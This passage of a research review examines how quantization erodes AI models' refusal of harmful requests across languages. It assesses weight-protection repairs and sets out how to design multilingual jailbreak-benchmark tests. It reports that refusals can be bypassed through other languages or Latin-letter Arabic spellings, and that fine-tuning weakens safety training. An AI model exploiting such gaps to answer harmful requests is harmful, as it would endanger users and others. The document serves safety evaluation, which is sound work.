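On average, the corrections recovered 72% of the loss in non-Latin scripts for Qwen and 74% for Llama, compared with 37% for Qwen and 53% for Llama in French and Spanish. Qwen's corrected perplexities were 1.3 to 1.7 times the full-precision values in all eight languages, close to the ratio of 1.35 for uncorrected English.

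Most of the damage was shared across languages, however. A single correction trained on Arabic, Japanese, Korean and French together recovered 64.6% of the loss in those languages, while separate corrections for each language recovered 65.4%. The separate corrections were better by 9 points in Arabic, 7 in Japanese and 3 in Korean, but worse by 16 in French. Some of the recovery may come from the extra training itself rather than from repairing quantization damage. The training and test samples come from the same web collection, so a little extra training on it would probably lower the perplexity of an unquantized model too. Training the same correction on the full-precision model would show by how much.

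On Global MMLU, a set of exam questions, Qwen's accuracy fell from 64.7% to 41.8% in English and from 50.0% to 28.1% in Korean. The two drops are about the same in points, although perplexity had risen far more in Korean. But Korean accuracy ended close to the 25% expected from guessing, so it had little room to fall further. The margin above guessing shrank from 40 points to 17 in English and from 25 points to 3 in Korean.

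The corrections improved accuracy on these questions much less than they improved perplexity. They recovered 28% of the accuracy lost outside English in Qwen, 17% in Llama and only 8.5% in the larger Qwen2.5-7B. *Language-Conditional Dequantization* suggests that the two smaller models differ because of where their errors occur. The worst rounding errors were in the second half of Qwen's layers but in the first half of Llama's, where they affect every later layer. Correcting only the first half of Llama's layers recovered more perplexity than correcting all of them, but less accuracy. That experiment is hard to rely on because its results for Chinese with every layer corrected (19% recovered in Qwen, 22% in Llama) contradict the 71% and 76% in the main results.

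The lesson for refusal is that a correction can repair most of the damage measured by perplexity and still leave most of the damage to behavior. The paper did not test refusal, and the models it repaired were not the instruction-tuned versions, so they had little refusal training to lose. In a chat model, the correction could do harm because it is a form of fine-tuning, and Al Hakim and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Qi and colleagues that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken safety training. The correction also depends on identifying the user's language, which is difficult when a request mixes languages.

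### Protecting weights at 16 bits

Al Hakim and colleagues followed up their tests in English, Korean and Arabic with a repair aimed directly at safety. They rank the weights by importance to safety and fairness, keep the top 60% at 16 bits and round the rest to 4 bits with AWQ. The approach adapts one that Guo, Jia and colleagues (2024) developed in *FairQuantize* for models that diagnose skin diseases.

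The ranking relies on gradients. The gradient of a loss with respect to a weight measures how fast the loss changes when the weight changes slightly. Squaring it and averaging over a set of examples gives the weight's sensitivity:

I(θ) = average of (∂L/∂θ)²

A weight's safety score is its sensitivity on harmful requests minus its sensitivity on ordinary ones:

SafeScore(θ) = I_safe(θ) − β·I_gen(θ)

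The fairness score has the same form, and the method ranks weights by the sum of the two. With β = 1, a weight with a sensitivity of 0.9 on harmful requests and 0.2 on ordinary ones scores 0.7. A weight with sensitivities of 0.5 and 0.8 scores −0.3 and is more likely to lose its precision, even though it also matters for safety. AWQ therefore rounds the weights that matter most for ordinary ability relative to safety and fairness.

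Each sensitivity came from 128 English examples. The harmful requests were from AdvBench and the ordinary ones from Dolly, a set of general instructions. The fairness score used StereoSet, a set of stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences, and Wikipedia text. The safety loss is described only as cross-entropy on AdvBench, so it is unclear which reply the model had to predict. AdvBench pairs each request with the opening of a compliant answer. If that opening was the target, the score measures how much each weight affects whether the model starts to comply.

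The table gives the safe share on MultiJail in percent.

| Model and language | Full precision | AWQ | AWQ with protected weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, English | 92.9 | 93.7 | 92.5 |
| Gemma, Korean | 50.9 | 45.3 | 54.5 |
| Gemma, Arabic | 57.1 | 56.0 | 62.4 |
| Llama, English | 83.3 | 80.6 | 90.3 |
| Llama, Korean | 15.2 | 9.6 | 66.1 |
| Llama, Arabic | 31.9 | 24.7 | 89.1 |
| Qwen, English | 87.1 | 87.7 | 88.6 |
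| Qwen, Korean | 81.3 | 80.2 | 90.1 |
| Qwen, Arabic | 81.4 | 77.6 | 89.1 |

In Korean and Arabic, the protected builds gave more safe replies than AWQ alone in all six cases, and more than the full-precision model too. If the gains are real, they suggest that the weights that drive refusal in English also drive it in Korean and Arabic, since the scores used no text in either language. This would fit the finding that a refusal direction computed in some languages often works in others.

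### Why the protected builds beat the originals

Preserving weights can at best preserve behavior, so a gain over full precision needs another explanation. For Llama, the most likely one is the suspiciously incoherent baseline, in which 46% of the Arabic replies were invalid. The protected build gave 89.1% safe replies, so at most 10.9% could have been invalid. Rounding 40% of the weights cannot explain a fall of at least 35 points. The protected build's results are also closer than the baseline's to the refusal rates that Aziz and colleagues measured in the original model. Al Hakim and colleagues may have run the original Llama in a way that garbled its Korean and Arabic, and the protected build in a way that did not. The rise in safe replies from 31.9% to 89.1% is therefore poor evidence that the repair works.

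Gemma and Qwen had more coherent baselines and gained 4 to 9 points over full precision in Korean and Arabic. The English-only tests on Llama with smaller shares of protected weights raise the same puzzle. Keeping every weight at 16 bits gives the original model and keeping none gives ordinary AWQ, so a method that only preserved behavior should give results between the two.

| Weights kept at 16 bits | Average bits per weight | Attack success, Do-Not-Answer (%) | Attack success, HEx-PHI (%) |
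|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (original) | 16 | 6.1 | 9.7 |
| 60% | 11.2 | 4.3 | 7.3 |
| 40% | 8.8 | 5.1 | 7.0 |
| 20% | 6.4 | 4.8 | 6.7 |
| 0% (AWQ) | 4 | 6.0 | 9.0 |

The partly protected builds complied less often than both extremes. This was also true when Al Hakim and colleagues chose which weights to protect using the safety score from *Q-resafe*. Attack success rates were then 3.4% to 4.0% on Do-Not-Answer.

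The selective rounding itself may have caused the gains. Guo and colleagues designed their method to make a model fairer than the original by rounding the weights that served the better-diagnosed groups. Rounding the weights that matter most for ordinary ability might likewise make a chat model refuse more often. Kaya's experiments showed that the pattern of a rounding error can have this effect without improving the model's recognition of harm. A software difference between the protected and unprotected builds could also have caused the gains.

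Al Hakim and colleagues checked that the choice of weights matters for fairness. They reversed the fairness score for Gemma so that the method protected the weights most tied to general ability. The combined score for fairness and language ability on StereoSet was then 64.9, compared with 66.0 for ordinary AWQ. A similar control for safety would protect a random 60% of the weights, or the lowest-scoring 60%, and count safe replies in all three languages.

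### Harmless requests and the cost in bits

A model that refused everything in Arabic would have a safe share of 100%, so the gains from protection could come partly from refusing more requests overall, including harmless ones. The study did not test harmless requests in Korean or Arabic. In English, the evidence against over-refusal is indirect. On AlpacaEval, the protected Llama won 74.4% of comparisons, against 66.8% for the original, and Gemma and Qwen also improved. A model that often refused ordinary English requests would have lost many of these comparisons. However, AlpacaEval contains few harmless requests that sound harmful, and a model tilted toward refusal would probably refuse those first.

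The published breakdown into unsafe and invalid replies covers only the unprotected builds, so it is also unclear how much of the gain is a fall in harmful compliance. In Korean and Arabic, the totals show a large fall only for Llama in Arabic, where the unsafe share was 21.4% at full precision and at most 10.9% with protection. For Qwen in Korean, the safe share rose by 8.8 points. Since 7.9% of the original model's replies were invalid, at least 0.9 points of that rise must come from fewer harmful replies.

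Protection also gives up much of the saving that quantization is for. With 60% of the weights at 16 bits and 40% at 4 bits, the average is

0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 4 = 11.2 bits per weight

A model with 8 billion weights, some of them protected, would take up about 11.2 gigabytes, compared with 16 at full precision, 8 in an 8-bit build and 4 in an ordinary 4-bit build. If the protected weights are scattered through the model, recording their positions can add as much as one bit per weight. Mixing formats within a layer also slows the model down, a problem AWQ was designed to avoid. Al Hakim and colleagues say that the method keeps the efficiency of quantization but give no figures for memory or speed.

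An 8-bit build is therefore the fairer comparison, and the working 8-bit builds in the same study lost little of their safe share in Korean or Arabic. Protecting 60% of the weights is worth the extra memory only if the gains over the original are real. Protecting 20% would be more attractive at 6.4 bits, but the published results at that level are for Llama in English. The repair also hasn't been tested where it is needed most, on Qwen with GPTQ in Korean and Arabic. Al Hakim and colleagues applied it to that build but tested it only on English safety and fairness benchmarks, where attack success on HEx-PHI fell from 15.0% to 13.7%, a difference of four requests out of 300.

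## What a multilingual safety test of a quantized model needs

It is too early to say whether any of these repairs protects refusal outside English, because almost nobody has tested quantized models with harmful requests in several languages. Most safety research covers only English. In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) surveyed papers from the conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main professional body for language processing. They collected nearly 300 papers with "safe" or "safety" in the abstract and dropped the 28% unrelated to the safety of language models.

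| Year | English only | Another language, or several |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6 | 1 |
| 2021 | 8 | 3 |
| 2022 | 11 | 2 |
| 2023 | 26 | 8 |
| 2024 | 118 | 35 |

English-only papers made up 77% of the 2024 total, about the same share as over the whole period. English appeared nearly ten times as often as Chinese, the second most studied language, and languages such as Swahili appeared mostly in papers that covered many languages at once. Of the English-only papers, 50.6% do not name the language they studied, so a reader can easily mistake an English refusal rate for a general one.

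Yong and colleagues looked at 24 top-ranked chat models with published technical reports. Twenty of the models supported many languages, but only five reports described safety training and adversarial testing in more than one language.

These counts stop in 2024 and don't track quantization. Nobody seems to have surveyed model cards for non-English refusal results from quantized builds, so it is unclear whether any developer publishes them. According to *QuantiBias*, reports on heavily quantized builds tend to cover capability more than safety.

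Such results would be useful for Tiny Aya, a small multilingual model from Cohere. Salamanca, Abagyan and colleagues (2026) report in *Tiny Aya* that it had an average safe share of 91.1% on MultiJail, the highest among the models they compared. The model has 3.35 billion weights and covers 70 languages, including all ten in MultiJail. According to Cohere's *Tiny Aya* documentation, it can run on any device, including phones. Its weights take up 6.7 gigabytes at 16 bits and about 1.7 at 4 bits, so many phone users will probably run a quantized copy. *Tiny Aya* doesn't state the bit width used for the 91.1% figure, and a 4-bit copy could score differently.

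A test also has to report each language separately, because an average can hide a failure in one of them. Yong and colleagues reanalyzed an earlier comparison in which Vicuna, an open chat model from 2023, had an average harmlessness score of 69.3 but scored 18.4 in Bengali. If quantization cut the share of safe responses by 20 points in one of ten languages and left the others unchanged, the average would fall by only 2 points.

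### Comparing the two builds

The tester should send the same prompts to the full-precision model and the quantized build, with the same conversation format, sampling settings and reply length limit. Both builds should come from the same original weights and run in the same software where possible. Otherwise a difference in refusal could come from the software or from an altered model rather than from quantization, as may have happened with the GPT-OSS build in the Bangla tests. When Kaya also tested builds in llama.cpp, each had its own 16-bit baseline in that program.

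The tester should also measure the bits per weight, because a build's name can be inaccurate. In *QuantiBias*, file names overstated the builds' compression by 11 to 40%, and a "2-bit" build of Qwen3.6-27B had 2.8 bits per weight. Two builds with the same label may therefore have lost different amounts of precision.

The test needs an 8-bit copy of the model as a control, to show how much the results change when quantization has done little damage. Without it, a tester could mistake ordinary label changes for lost safety, since 8-bit rounding changed 3–10% of labels in Kaya's English tests without changing the overall rate. The control has to run in every language, because refusals in Javanese, Bengali and Swahili already vary more between attempts. A format that rounds only the weights, such as Q8_0, is better than LLM.int8(), whose replies can depend on which other requests are in the same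 batch.

### Lost safety or lost language

The labels need a category for invalid replies. Cohere Labs' *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break* reports an extreme case from testing a multilingual model on requests that mixed languages. The model refused 66% of the requests, but a judge with only two labels, safe and unsafe, would have rated it 96% safe. Most of the difference was confused replies, which could become refusals or harmful compliance as models get better at reading mixed text.

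Harmless requests show whether a build that refuses more has become safer or just refuses more of everything. If refusal of harmful and harmless requests falls together, the model has become more willing to answer in general. In Kaya's English tests, the 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B's refusal rate was 6.4 points lower on safe requests that merely sound dangerous, although the change was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The harmless requests should resemble the harmful ones in topic and wording, as the harmless counterparts in *Minionese* are meant to do, because general instructions such as "write a poem" are too easy to distinguish from harmful requests.

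The capability control in each language should test reading comprehension, because the model has to understand a request to recognize that it is harmful. A writing test would help too, since quantization can damage the two skills by different amounts. The unquantized model has to score well above chance on the control, or the score will have little room to fall after quantization.

| Refusal of harmful requests | Refusal of harmless requests | Reading score | Likely explanation |
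|---|---|---|---|
| falls | steady | steady | the model separates harmful from harmless requests less well |
| falls | falls | steady | the model is more willing to answer everything |
| falls | either | falls | the model has lost some of its ability in the language |
| rises | rises | steady | the model refuses more of everything |

A rise in harmful compliance is a problem for users whatever the cause. The capability control helps identify the cause, which determines the repair. Multilingual calibration text might restore lost language ability, while a model that has kept its language ability but refuses fewer harmful requests probably needs more safety training.

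### Checking the translations

Native speakers should check the translated requests before the test. Those who rated a sample of MultiJail's translations for Zhang and colleagues found problems in 11%. Even a perfect translation can change what a request means to a reader. Zhang and colleagues also had native speakers examine 30 flawless translations that models were unusually likely or unlikely to refuse. Twelve involved cultural or conceptual differences, such as references to American institutions or wording that sounded less threatening in the other language.

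Mistranslations distort the refusal gap more than the effect of quantization, because both builds receive the same faulty prompts, but they can still make that effect look smaller. If 11% of the prompts have lost their harmful meaning and the judge labels every reply to them safe, a true 5-point fall in the safe share will appear as about 4.5 points. The English originals need checking too, since some are harmless.

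The test also needs prompts in the spellings people use naturally. Yong and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Al Ghanim and colleagues in which models refused harmful requests in standard Arabic script but answered them in Arabizi, the Latin-letter spelling that many Arabic speakers use online. Sending the same requests in both forms would change the script while keeping the language constant, which no pair of languages in MultiJail allows. It would not fully isolate the effect of script, because models have probably seen much less Arabizi than standard Arabic.

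### Checking the judge in each language

Two models used as safety judges can agree on replies in English but disagree on replies in other languages. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 as judges of the same MultiJail replies from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Each cell gives the number of replies labeled safe, unsafe and invalid.

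| Language | GPT-4o | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| English | 305 / 9 / 0 | 307 / 8 / 0 |
| Arabic | 267 / 32 / 16 | 271 / 38 / 6 |
| Korean | 267 / 34 / 13 | 264 / 49 / 2 |
| Bengali | 268 / 39 / 8 | 268 / 44 / 3 |
| Swahili | 88 / 129 / 94 | 111 / 133 / 71 |

In Korean, the judges' unsafe counts differ by 15 replies, or 4.8 points, which is more than the 3.2-point rise in harmful compliance that Al Hakim and colleagues measured in Korean after quantizing Qwen with GPTQ. In Swahili, the safe shares differ by 7.3 points. Using one judge for both builds removes much of this problem, unless the judge makes different mistakes on the quantized model's replies. Native speakers therefore need to label replies from both builds.

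Few studies check their judges this carefully. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reviews how researchers have validated model judges. The researchers in one Arabic study acknowledged that their judge might be unreliable in Arabic but never measured its reliability. Others reported only whether their judge repeated its rankings, which a consistently wrong judge would also do.

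Where people did check, agreement was moderate to good. In *IndicSafe* (2026), a study of South Asian languages, 18 bilingual annotators checked 3,000 replies, and their agreement with GPT-4o averaged a kappa of 0.63 across languages. In *AfriGuard* (2026), which covers African languages, three reviewers agreed with more than 87% of the judge's labels. Raw agreement can be high by chance when most replies get the same label. If humans and the judge each called 90% of replies safe, they would agree on 82% by chance, and 87% agreement would give a kappa of only 0.28.

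The number of replies per language also matters. Zhang and colleagues found good agreement between people and GPT-5.2 (kappa 0.80 to 0.83), but they compared only 30 replies in each of ten languages, and in seven of those languages the evaluators relied on Google Translate or read English. With 30 replies, an agreement rate of 90% has a standard error of about 5.5 percentage points. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) recommends keeping human oversight, especially for subtle harms. In the multilingual testing exercise it describes, the human label took precedence whenever it differed from the judge's.

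Kaya's method would reduce the human labeling this requires. In the main English test, a person labeled every pair of replies whose labels from the judge differed between the two builds, plus 25 random pairs from each group in which the labels matched. Weighting each group by its size then gave an estimate for the whole set. With 315 prompts and 15% changed labels, a person would label about 97 pairs per language instead of 315. Kaya also hid which build had written each reply, so that the annotator could not expect the quantized one to be worse.

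### How many prompts it takes

The standard error of a measured rate p over n prompts is √(p(1 − p)/n). With MultiJail's 315 prompts and a safe share of 80%, that is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 315) = 0.0225, or about 2.3 points

If the tester treats the two builds as independent samples, the standard error of the change between them is larger by a factor of √2, or 3.2 points. Excess loss combines two such changes, which raises the standard error by another factor of √2 to 4.5 points and gives a 95% interval of about 9 points either way. A measured excess loss of 5 points, close to the 4-bit averages for Korean and Arabic, would be compatible with no excess loss.

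Because both builds answer the same prompts, the tester can do better by comparing the labels prompt by prompt. Prompts that both builds refuse, or both answer, then add no noise. If d is the share of prompts whose label changes and s is the net shift, the standard error of the shift is

√((d − s²) / n)

If 15% of labels change and the safe share falls by 5 points, about 32 prompts have gone from safe to not safe and 16 the other way. The standard error is √((0.15 − 0.0025)/315), or about 2.2 points instead of 3.2. In Kaya's test of Llama-3.2-3B on 400 jailbreak prompts, 54 labels changed one way and 13 the other. The formula gives an interval of 6.4 to 14.1 points for the fall in compliance, close to the 6.2 to 14.0 that Kaya got by repeatedly resampling the prompts.

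An excess loss combines two of these shifts, one in each language, so its standard error is about 3.1 points when 15% of labels change in both. To detect a true effect four times out of five with a 5% false-alarm rate, a test needs an effect about 2.8 times the standard error. This gives the number of prompts needed per language:

n = (2.8 / effect)² × (variance per prompt)

For a 3-point excess loss with paired prompts, the variance is about 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.30, so n is about 2,600.

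| Design | Standard error with 315 prompts | Smallest excess loss reliably detected | Prompts needed to detect 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one reply per prompt | 4.5 | 12.6 | 5,600 |
| Paired, one reply per prompt | 3.1 | 8.6 | 2,600 |
| Paired, ten replies per prompt | 2.0 | 5.5 | 1,050 |

The last row assumes that two-thirds of the variance comes from the random choice of tokens and the rest from differences between prompts. Averaging ten replies per prompt cuts the first part to a tenth but does not reduce the second. The true split is unknown and probably varies by language, but Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that repetition helps a lot. In their data, a single safety factor explained 24% of the variance with one reply per prompt and 73% with ten.

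Even with ten replies per request, MultiJail alone is too small to detect a 3-point excess loss. For Korean, Arabic and Swahili, testers could combine its 315 requests with the 385 in *Minionese* and the 572 that Aziz and colleagues used. If none overlap, that makes 1,272 requests, which is enough for the ten-reply design.

Averaging the paired excess loss over nine languages lowers its standard error only from 3.1 points to about 2.3, because every language is compared with the same English result, whose error doesn't average out. Testing more languages also raises the chance of at least one false alarm, which reaches 37% with nine independent tests at the 5% level. The tester therefore needs a correction such as Holm's, which Kaya used, and should choose the main comparison before seeing the results.

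A small test can also make a build look safer than it is. A test of 315 prompts may show no significant loss in Swahili even though the true loss could be several points. Kaya called two builds equivalent only if the 90% interval of the change lay entirely within 5 points of zero. A claim that a build is safe in a language needs a similar rule, with the margin set in advance.

### The proposed ten-language experiment

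The closest plan to this design is the student project on Manifund, which would run MultiJail and the Belebele reading test on 16-bit and 4-bit NF4 copies of Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. If refusal fell more in some languages than in others, the student would examine the activations to see whether quantization had weakened the recognition of harm or the later step that produces a refusal. The student acknowledges that the hypothesis may be wrong and promises to report negative results.

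The models, datasets and test code are ready, and the student asks for $500 to run the core experiment or $1,200 to add repeats and robustness checks. As of August 19, 2026, nobody had pledged any money on Manifund. No results seem to have appeared since.

The proposal would fill the main gaps in Al Hakim and colleagues' test, but it does not mention an 8-bit control, harmless requests or native speakers. The student checked the safety judge against WildGuard, a classifier built for English, so the check is weak evidence that the judge works in Swahili.

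Soualhi chose NF4 to exclude calibration language as a cause of any loss, so finding no excess loss with NF4 would not rule out excess loss with GPTQ, which caused the largest losses in Korean and Arabic. The Llama model is also a risky choice, since about half of its Korean and Arabic replies in Al Hakim and colleagues' test were invalid even before quantization.

With one reply per prompt and paired analysis, the project could reliably detect only an excess loss of about 9 points or more in a single language. The repeats in the larger budget would help detect smaller losses. Each pass through the prompts takes 12,600 replies for the two models at two precisions. Adding an 8-bit copy of each model would raise that to 18,900.
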